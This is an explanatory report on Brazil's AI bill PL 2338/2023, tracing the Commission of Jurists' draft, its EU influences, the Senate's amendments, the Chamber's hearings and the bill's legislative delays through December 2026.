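After the refusal, the woman can ask why she got that score. The bill as filed gives 15 days for an answer, which can be extended once by another 15. If the score relied on a debt she has already paid, she can contest it and have the data corrected. She can also ask for a person to review the decision.

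Perhaps the data were correct, but her address in a poor neighbourhood pulled her score down. The bill's definition of indirect discrimination covers apparently neutral criteria that disadvantage a particular group without a reasonable and legitimate justification. She could use this definition to challenge the score, and the lender would probably reply that addresses help to predict defaults. A judge or the authority would have to decide whether that justification is reasonable and legitimate.

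She has no right to the loan itself. The bank can explain its decision, have an employee review it and refuse her again. If an unlawful refusal causes her a loss, she can claim compensation without proving fault. She probably could already, because Brazilian courts treat bank customers as consumers.

She would gain more from the right to an explanation. Unlike article 20 of the LGPD, the draft also covers recommendations and predictions, so the bank could not avoid explaining a score just because an employee had approved the refusal. When the Commission delivered its report, Bioni used credit as an example and spoke of decisions that are "totally or partially" automated.

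### What came from Europe

The draft clearly borrows from the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. At the first meeting, Villas Bôas Cueva mentioned the EU's plan to regulate according to risk and gave some of its examples, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability. The Brazilian draft bans both, in very similar words. Schertel Mendes argued that these bans changed little in Brazil, because the Consumer Defence Code already prohibited many such practices.

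| Subject | EU proposal of 2021 | Commission of Jurists' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Harmful subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities | The same three |
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned in public places, with exceptions | Allowed only if a specific federal law sets the conditions |
| High-risk uses | A list of uses, plus products already under EU safety law | A single list, which includes medical uses and some autonomous vehicles |
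| Rights to an explanation and to contest a result | None | Yes, for systems of any risk class |
| Compensation for harm | Not covered | Strict liability or presumed fault, depending on risk |

The chapter on rights is the draft's biggest difference from the EU proposal. The EU added a right to an explanation to the final AI Act in 2024, but only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The EU proposal was also mainly a product safety law, with formal checks that high-risk systems meet the rules before they go on sale. The Brazilian draft relies more on impact assessments and on complaints by the people affected.

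The liability rules also have a European model, although they are not in the AI Act. At the hearings, Dora Kaufman, a professor in São Paulo, described a European Parliament proposal with strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for the rest. The draft divides liability the same way. *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) notes that the report also drew on international principles recommended by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as PL 21/2020 had done.

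The European text was still changing. Ministers from EU governments were due to discuss their version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022 (Conselho da União Europeia, 2022), the day the Commission of Jurists delivered its report.

### Criticism of the membership

Six days after Pacheco created the Commission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a civil society coalition that then had 51 member organisations, criticised its membership in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The coalition welcomed the Commission but objected that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and did not reflect Brazil's regions. It also argued that AI regulation is about more than data governance and needs computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists as well as lawyers. Data Privacy Brasil's research association signed the letter, even though Bioni was a member of the Commission.

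The coalition's letter asked Pacheco to appoint more members, but the Commission had the same 18 members in December as in March. No one mentioned the letter at the first meeting, although several members promised to listen to a wide range of people. The hearings partly fulfilled that promise. The panel on discrimination was due to include Silvio Almeida, a leading scholar of structural racism, and the programme listed several computer scientists.

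Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) concluded that the more varied speakers had partly solved the problem. This was fairly generous for a critic that had signed the letter. But speakers at the April hearing had 15 minutes each, while the commission's members spent months on the text and were the only ones who could vote on it.

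The draft stopped short of what people had asked for at the hearings, most clearly on facial recognition. By Schertel Mendes's own account, the panellists on risk agreed that some uses should or could be banned, and their examples included facial recognition in policing and machines that make life-or-death decisions. Neither is among the draft's three bans. Under the draft, the police could use live facial recognition only after Congress passed a separate law.

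## What has Congress done with the bill?

The Senate softened several of the duties in the Commission of Jurists' draft, added rules on copyright, work and generative AI, and passed the bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies received it in early 2025 and had not voted on it by 5 December 2026.

### The Senate committee

In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine the new bill together with the older ones. Its rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes of the PL, the main opposition party. The committee had a limit of 120 days but took about sixteen months.

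The Senate's temporary committee on AI held a friendly hearing on the Commission's report on 17 October 2023. All five speakers had been members of the Commission, and they finished in 69 minutes, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Schertel Mendes spoke first and presented the bill's combination of rights, risk classes and shared supervision. She insisted that a person or company, never the system itself, must always answer for what a system does. She also warned that generative AI could spread disinformation in the 2024 municipal elections.

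Two of her colleagues were more open about what the bill lacked. Juliano Maranhão pointed out that neither the bill nor PL 21/2020, the Chamber's short bill of principles, addressed the obstacles to AI investment in Brazil, such as rigid public procurement and weak links between universities and industry. The Commission had discussed rules to address such obstacles but left them out. He wanted the Senate to reconsider, because foundation models (large general models that other products build on) cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Brazil had to decide whether to build them or only use them. Thiago Sombra suspected that startups and smaller developers did not yet understand how the bill would affect them.

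The other two speakers answered the complaint that the bill was too detailed. Bruno Bioni argued that a principle of non-discrimination achieves nothing unless people have a right to an explanation and companies must assess their systems' impact. Fabrício da Mota Alves said that Brazilian courts reinterpret even clear laws, so a vague one would give companies less certainty.

Gomes complained instead that he had heard many warnings about the Commission's report, but nobody had brought him a specific change. One critic had talked to him for five minutes and could not name a solution. As rapporteur, he asked the jurists to follow the remaining hearings and pass on any precise requests, which kept the Commission's members close to the drafting after their mandate had ended.

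### What the Senate changed

Groups did ask for precise changes to the bill. The CTIA approved Gomes's substitute text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December in a symbolic vote, which left no record of how each senator voted. Senators do not have to disclose which group asked for an amendment, so the last column of this table lists the groups that most visibly wanted each change.

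| Subject | Bill as filed, May 2023 | Text the Senate passed, December 2024 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Three bans; every supplier must do a preliminary assessment | More bans, including autonomous weapons and tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime; the assessment is optional for most systems | Digital rights groups for the bans; business groups for the optional assessment |
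| Rights | Six rights, whatever the risk class | Three for everyone; explanation, contestation and human review only for high-risk systems | Technology and agribusiness associations |
| Civil liability | Strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for the rest | The existing civil and consumer codes apply; judges can shift the burden of proof to the company | Business groups, and lawyers who thought the codes were enough |
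| Supervisor | The government chooses one | The ANPD coordinates a system of sector regulators | The ANPD itself; sector regulators wanted to keep their own powers |
| Copyright | Research bodies, journalists, libraries and museums may mine protected works | A similar exception, but commercial developers must disclose the works they use, respect refusals and pay | Musicians, publishers and news companies |
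| Workers' protection | Hiring and staff management tools are high-risk | The same, plus official guidelines on job losses, training and working conditions | Trade unions |

The hardest bargaining was over whether to put the algorithms that recommend posts on social networks on the high-risk list, which the Commission had never proposed. An earlier version of Gomes's text included them. Opposition senators saw this as a way to regulate speech, and Gomes removed the item to get the bill through the committee. Digital rights groups regarded the removal as one of the worst losses of the process, since few AI systems reach more Brazilians.

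The Senate's text bans live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people and fugitives. The police would no longer have to wait for Congress to pass a separate law, as the Commission's draft required, so the new rule may not be stricter even though it is worded as a ban. Whether it protects people better depends on how judges read the exceptions.

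The changes also matter to people like the woman who was refused a loan. The Senate's high-risk list no longer mentions credit assessment, but it does cover access to essential services, including private ones, and she could argue that a bank loan is one of these. If she lost that argument, she could rely only on article 20 of the LGPD for an explanation of her score.

The Senate did more than the Commission on two points. It set duties for developers of generative and general-purpose AI, and it added measures to support research and investment, much as Maranhão had asked. Overall, the text requires less of ordinary companies that use AI and more of the few that build large models.

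### The Chamber's hearings

The Chamber set up a Special Committee on the bill in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee devoted its first working meeting to a work plan, then heard outside speakers on eleven days between 10 June and 30 September. The hearings covered definitions and regulatory models first, then fundamental rights, governance, competitiveness, infrastructure and sandboxes, copyright, and AI in public services. Regional seminars, which Canziani said would present successful uses of AI, followed from 10 October. Ribeiro's report was due that December.

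In *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) studied who spoke at the hearings and what they argued about. The researchers worked for Data Privacy Brasil, which Bioni helps to direct and which sent him to the first hearing, so their own organisation took part in the hearings. They followed every session, summarised the speeches, checked the summaries against the official records from July onwards and sorted speakers into four sectors by the affiliation on the guest list.

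They found that business had the largest share at 33.1%, followed by government with 27.7%, civil society with 21.6% and academia with 15%. These figures add up to only 97.4%. Each figure is an average of the percentages for each hearing, and by that method academia should have 17.6%, which brings the total to 100%. Averaging also gives a hearing with five speakers the same weight as one with eight. Counting the 71 speakers in their session tables gives the same ranking, with 24 from business, 21 from government, 14 from civil society and 12 from academia.

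The civil society figure needs more caution because it includes the heads of Pró-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, and SNEL, the book publishers' union. It also includes Conexis, the association of telecoms operators, which Rodrigues and colleagues class as private in their list of participants but as civil society in their table for the hearing. If these three count as business, the business share rises to 38%. Idec, Brazil's best-known consumer association, is not on the list. The researchers acknowledge that some groups are hard to classify, and they did not examine how much companies backed them.

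The speakers also varied by subject. No civil society group took part in the three hearings on competitiveness, infrastructure and sandboxes, where deputies discussed what the law might cost and what the state should pay for. None of the speakers at those hearings was mainly concerned with the people affected by AI. Four of the eleven hearings had no academic speaker.

### Cost, copyright and rights

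Industry speakers told the committee that rigid rules would keep new developers out of the market and add compliance costs that only large companies can absorb. Some wanted a safe harbour, under which a company that follows recognised international standards would count as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. Others wanted separate rules for foundation models and for the products built on them, and compared the two to an engine and a car. This separation is reasonable because a small firm that adapts someone else's model may be unable to document how the original developer trained it.

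Supporters of the bill reply that clear rules reduce legal risk, which makes investment easier. They add that the duties already increase with risk, so most small firms would face few of them. Neither side offered much evidence. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Sombra quoted an estimate from the Fundação Getulio Vargas that AI could add up to 6.5% to Brazil's GDP, but the estimate does not measure how a law would affect GDP. Rodrigues and colleagues write that there is no sign that well-made regulation harms innovation, but they also cite no data.

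Digital rights groups, by contrast, worry that the Senate has already given away too much. They object to the removal of social media algorithms, the exceptions for facial recognition and the optional preliminary assessment. The last objection seems the strongest, because a supplier that skips the assessment can treat its system as ordinary and not grant the stronger rights until a regulator notices. The industry answers that a compulsory assessment of every chatbot and spam filter would produce paperwork and little safety, and that regulators can still reclassify a system, though this works only if they have enough staff to check.

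The argument over the supervisor is also about staffing. Some speakers feared that the ANPD, which already enforces the LGPD, would have too much to do, and preferred a new body. Others thought a new body would be slower and more expensive to set up. Opinion was also divided over the rules for public bodies. Some of these bodies wanted lighter rules for small towns, while some specialists and companies wanted the same rules for everyone.

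Rodrigues and colleagues describe copyright as one of the most heated disputes. Publishers and the cultural sector want to keep the Senate's chapter, which provides for payment when a developer uses protected works to train a model. Most technology companies answered that licensing so many works in advance is impractical and that trying to do so would drive investment away. They proposed that owners who object do so electronically, for example in the file that lists which pages web crawlers should not visit. They also proposed that any payment depend on what a model produces or go through a collective fund.

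The proposed electronic refusal comes too late for works that developers have already copied, and it leaves the effort to authors. The proposed payment for training would compensate them, but someone would have to decide what one song among millions is worth. A collective fund would avoid pricing each work and is probably the most likely compromise, although publishers and developers would still have to agree on the total.

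At a debate in August 2026, after the hearings, specialists and government representatives again called for a law that protects journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

### Schertel Mendes and the centre after 2023

Schertel Mendes continued to speak on the bill in several capacities. At the 2023 Senate hearing, she said she was speaking as a professor at the University of Brasília and at IDP, where she coordinated the professional master's programme, and as president of the digital law commission of the Brazilian Bar Association's Federal Council. She did not mention the centre. When she testified to the Special Committee on 10 June 2025, the guest list gave her affiliations as the Commission of Jurists, IDP and the University of Brasília. She and Bioni, who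 had both helped draft the bill, were two of the six speakers that day, at the committee's first hearing with outside guests.

Two more people with links to IDP spoke that year. Alisson Possa represented the school at the 8 July hearing on fundamental rights. Victor Fernandes, whom IDP had named as a coordinator of the centre a few months earlier, spoke on competitiveness on 12 August, but he represented the competition authority Cade.

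The centre acted under its own name mainly through its AI lab's reports and events. It supported the IDP seminar of 31 July 2025, which took place midway through the Special Committee's hearings. Ribeiro, one of the listed speakers, was still collecting opinions for his report at the time.

Schertel Mendes defended the April 2024 text in published work with Beatriz Kira. That text narrowed the rights in her own draft, but she accepted the weaker version to keep the draft's structure.

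In June 2026 Ribeiro also spoke at IDP's largest event, the Lisbon Forum, on a panel about technological sovereignty and innovation. He called for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The forum belongs to IDP and its partners, so his appearance is not evidence of work by the centre.

### The delays of 2026

The Special Committee missed its target of December 2025. That month the government sent Congress a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, on the supervisory system. Under the Constitution, only the President can propose laws that create or reorganise executive bodies, so a court might have struck down the Senate's rules on the ANPD's new role.

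In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, ruled out a vote on the bill that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate before moving ahead, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) and Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*.

His caution makes sense because Pacheco filed the Commission's text as a new Senate bill, so the Senate can reject any changes the Chamber makes. If the Senate had instead amended PL 21/2020, which started in the Chamber, the Chamber would have made the final decision. Deputies who pass a text without the Senate's agreement could waste months of work and leave the 2024 version intact.

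By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In the meantime, companies had to follow the electoral court's rules on AI for the campaign.

In June, while the AI bill was pending, the Science, Technology and Innovation Committee approved a separate proposal on consumers and AI, with transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If it became law, it could give consumers some of the protection that the Senate reserved for high-risk systems. Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026) reports that Ribeiro wanted Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres but refused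 to put them in the AI bill.

Ribeiro was still rapporteur on 11 November, when he told a business conference in Brasília that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology and that the rules need flexible ways to change often (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). Ribeiro gave no date in the speech for his report. His idea would probably mean fewer rules in the law and more in regulations. That would keep the law current but also move many of the disputes over rights and cost from Congress to the ANPD.

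The government's priorities for the end of the year were betting, the debt relief programme Desenrola and the regulation of big technology companies, according to Verenicz (2026), in *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos*. The last of these advanced on 3 December, when the Chamber passed PL 4675/2025 by 311 votes to 160. That competition bill strengthens Cade's powers over digital platforms and does not affect the progress of PL 2338/2023.

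A day earlier, Motta had announced three weeks of concentrated voting before the recess. He promised to deal with pending bills and singled out the budget, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso*. He did not mention AI. RedeTV!'s *Congresso reúne ao menos 17 pendências nas duas últimas semanas* (2026) lists the bill among at least 17 items still waiting in Congress on 5 December, with a deadline of 22 December.

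A vote before the recess looks unlikely, since Ribeiro has not presented a report and the budget comes first. If the Chamber runs out of time, the bill will remain active, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills from the Senate when a legislature ends. But the Special Committee will dissolve, as temporary committees do at that point. The new Congress, which sits from February 2027 and leans further to the right, would have to decide who studies the bill next.
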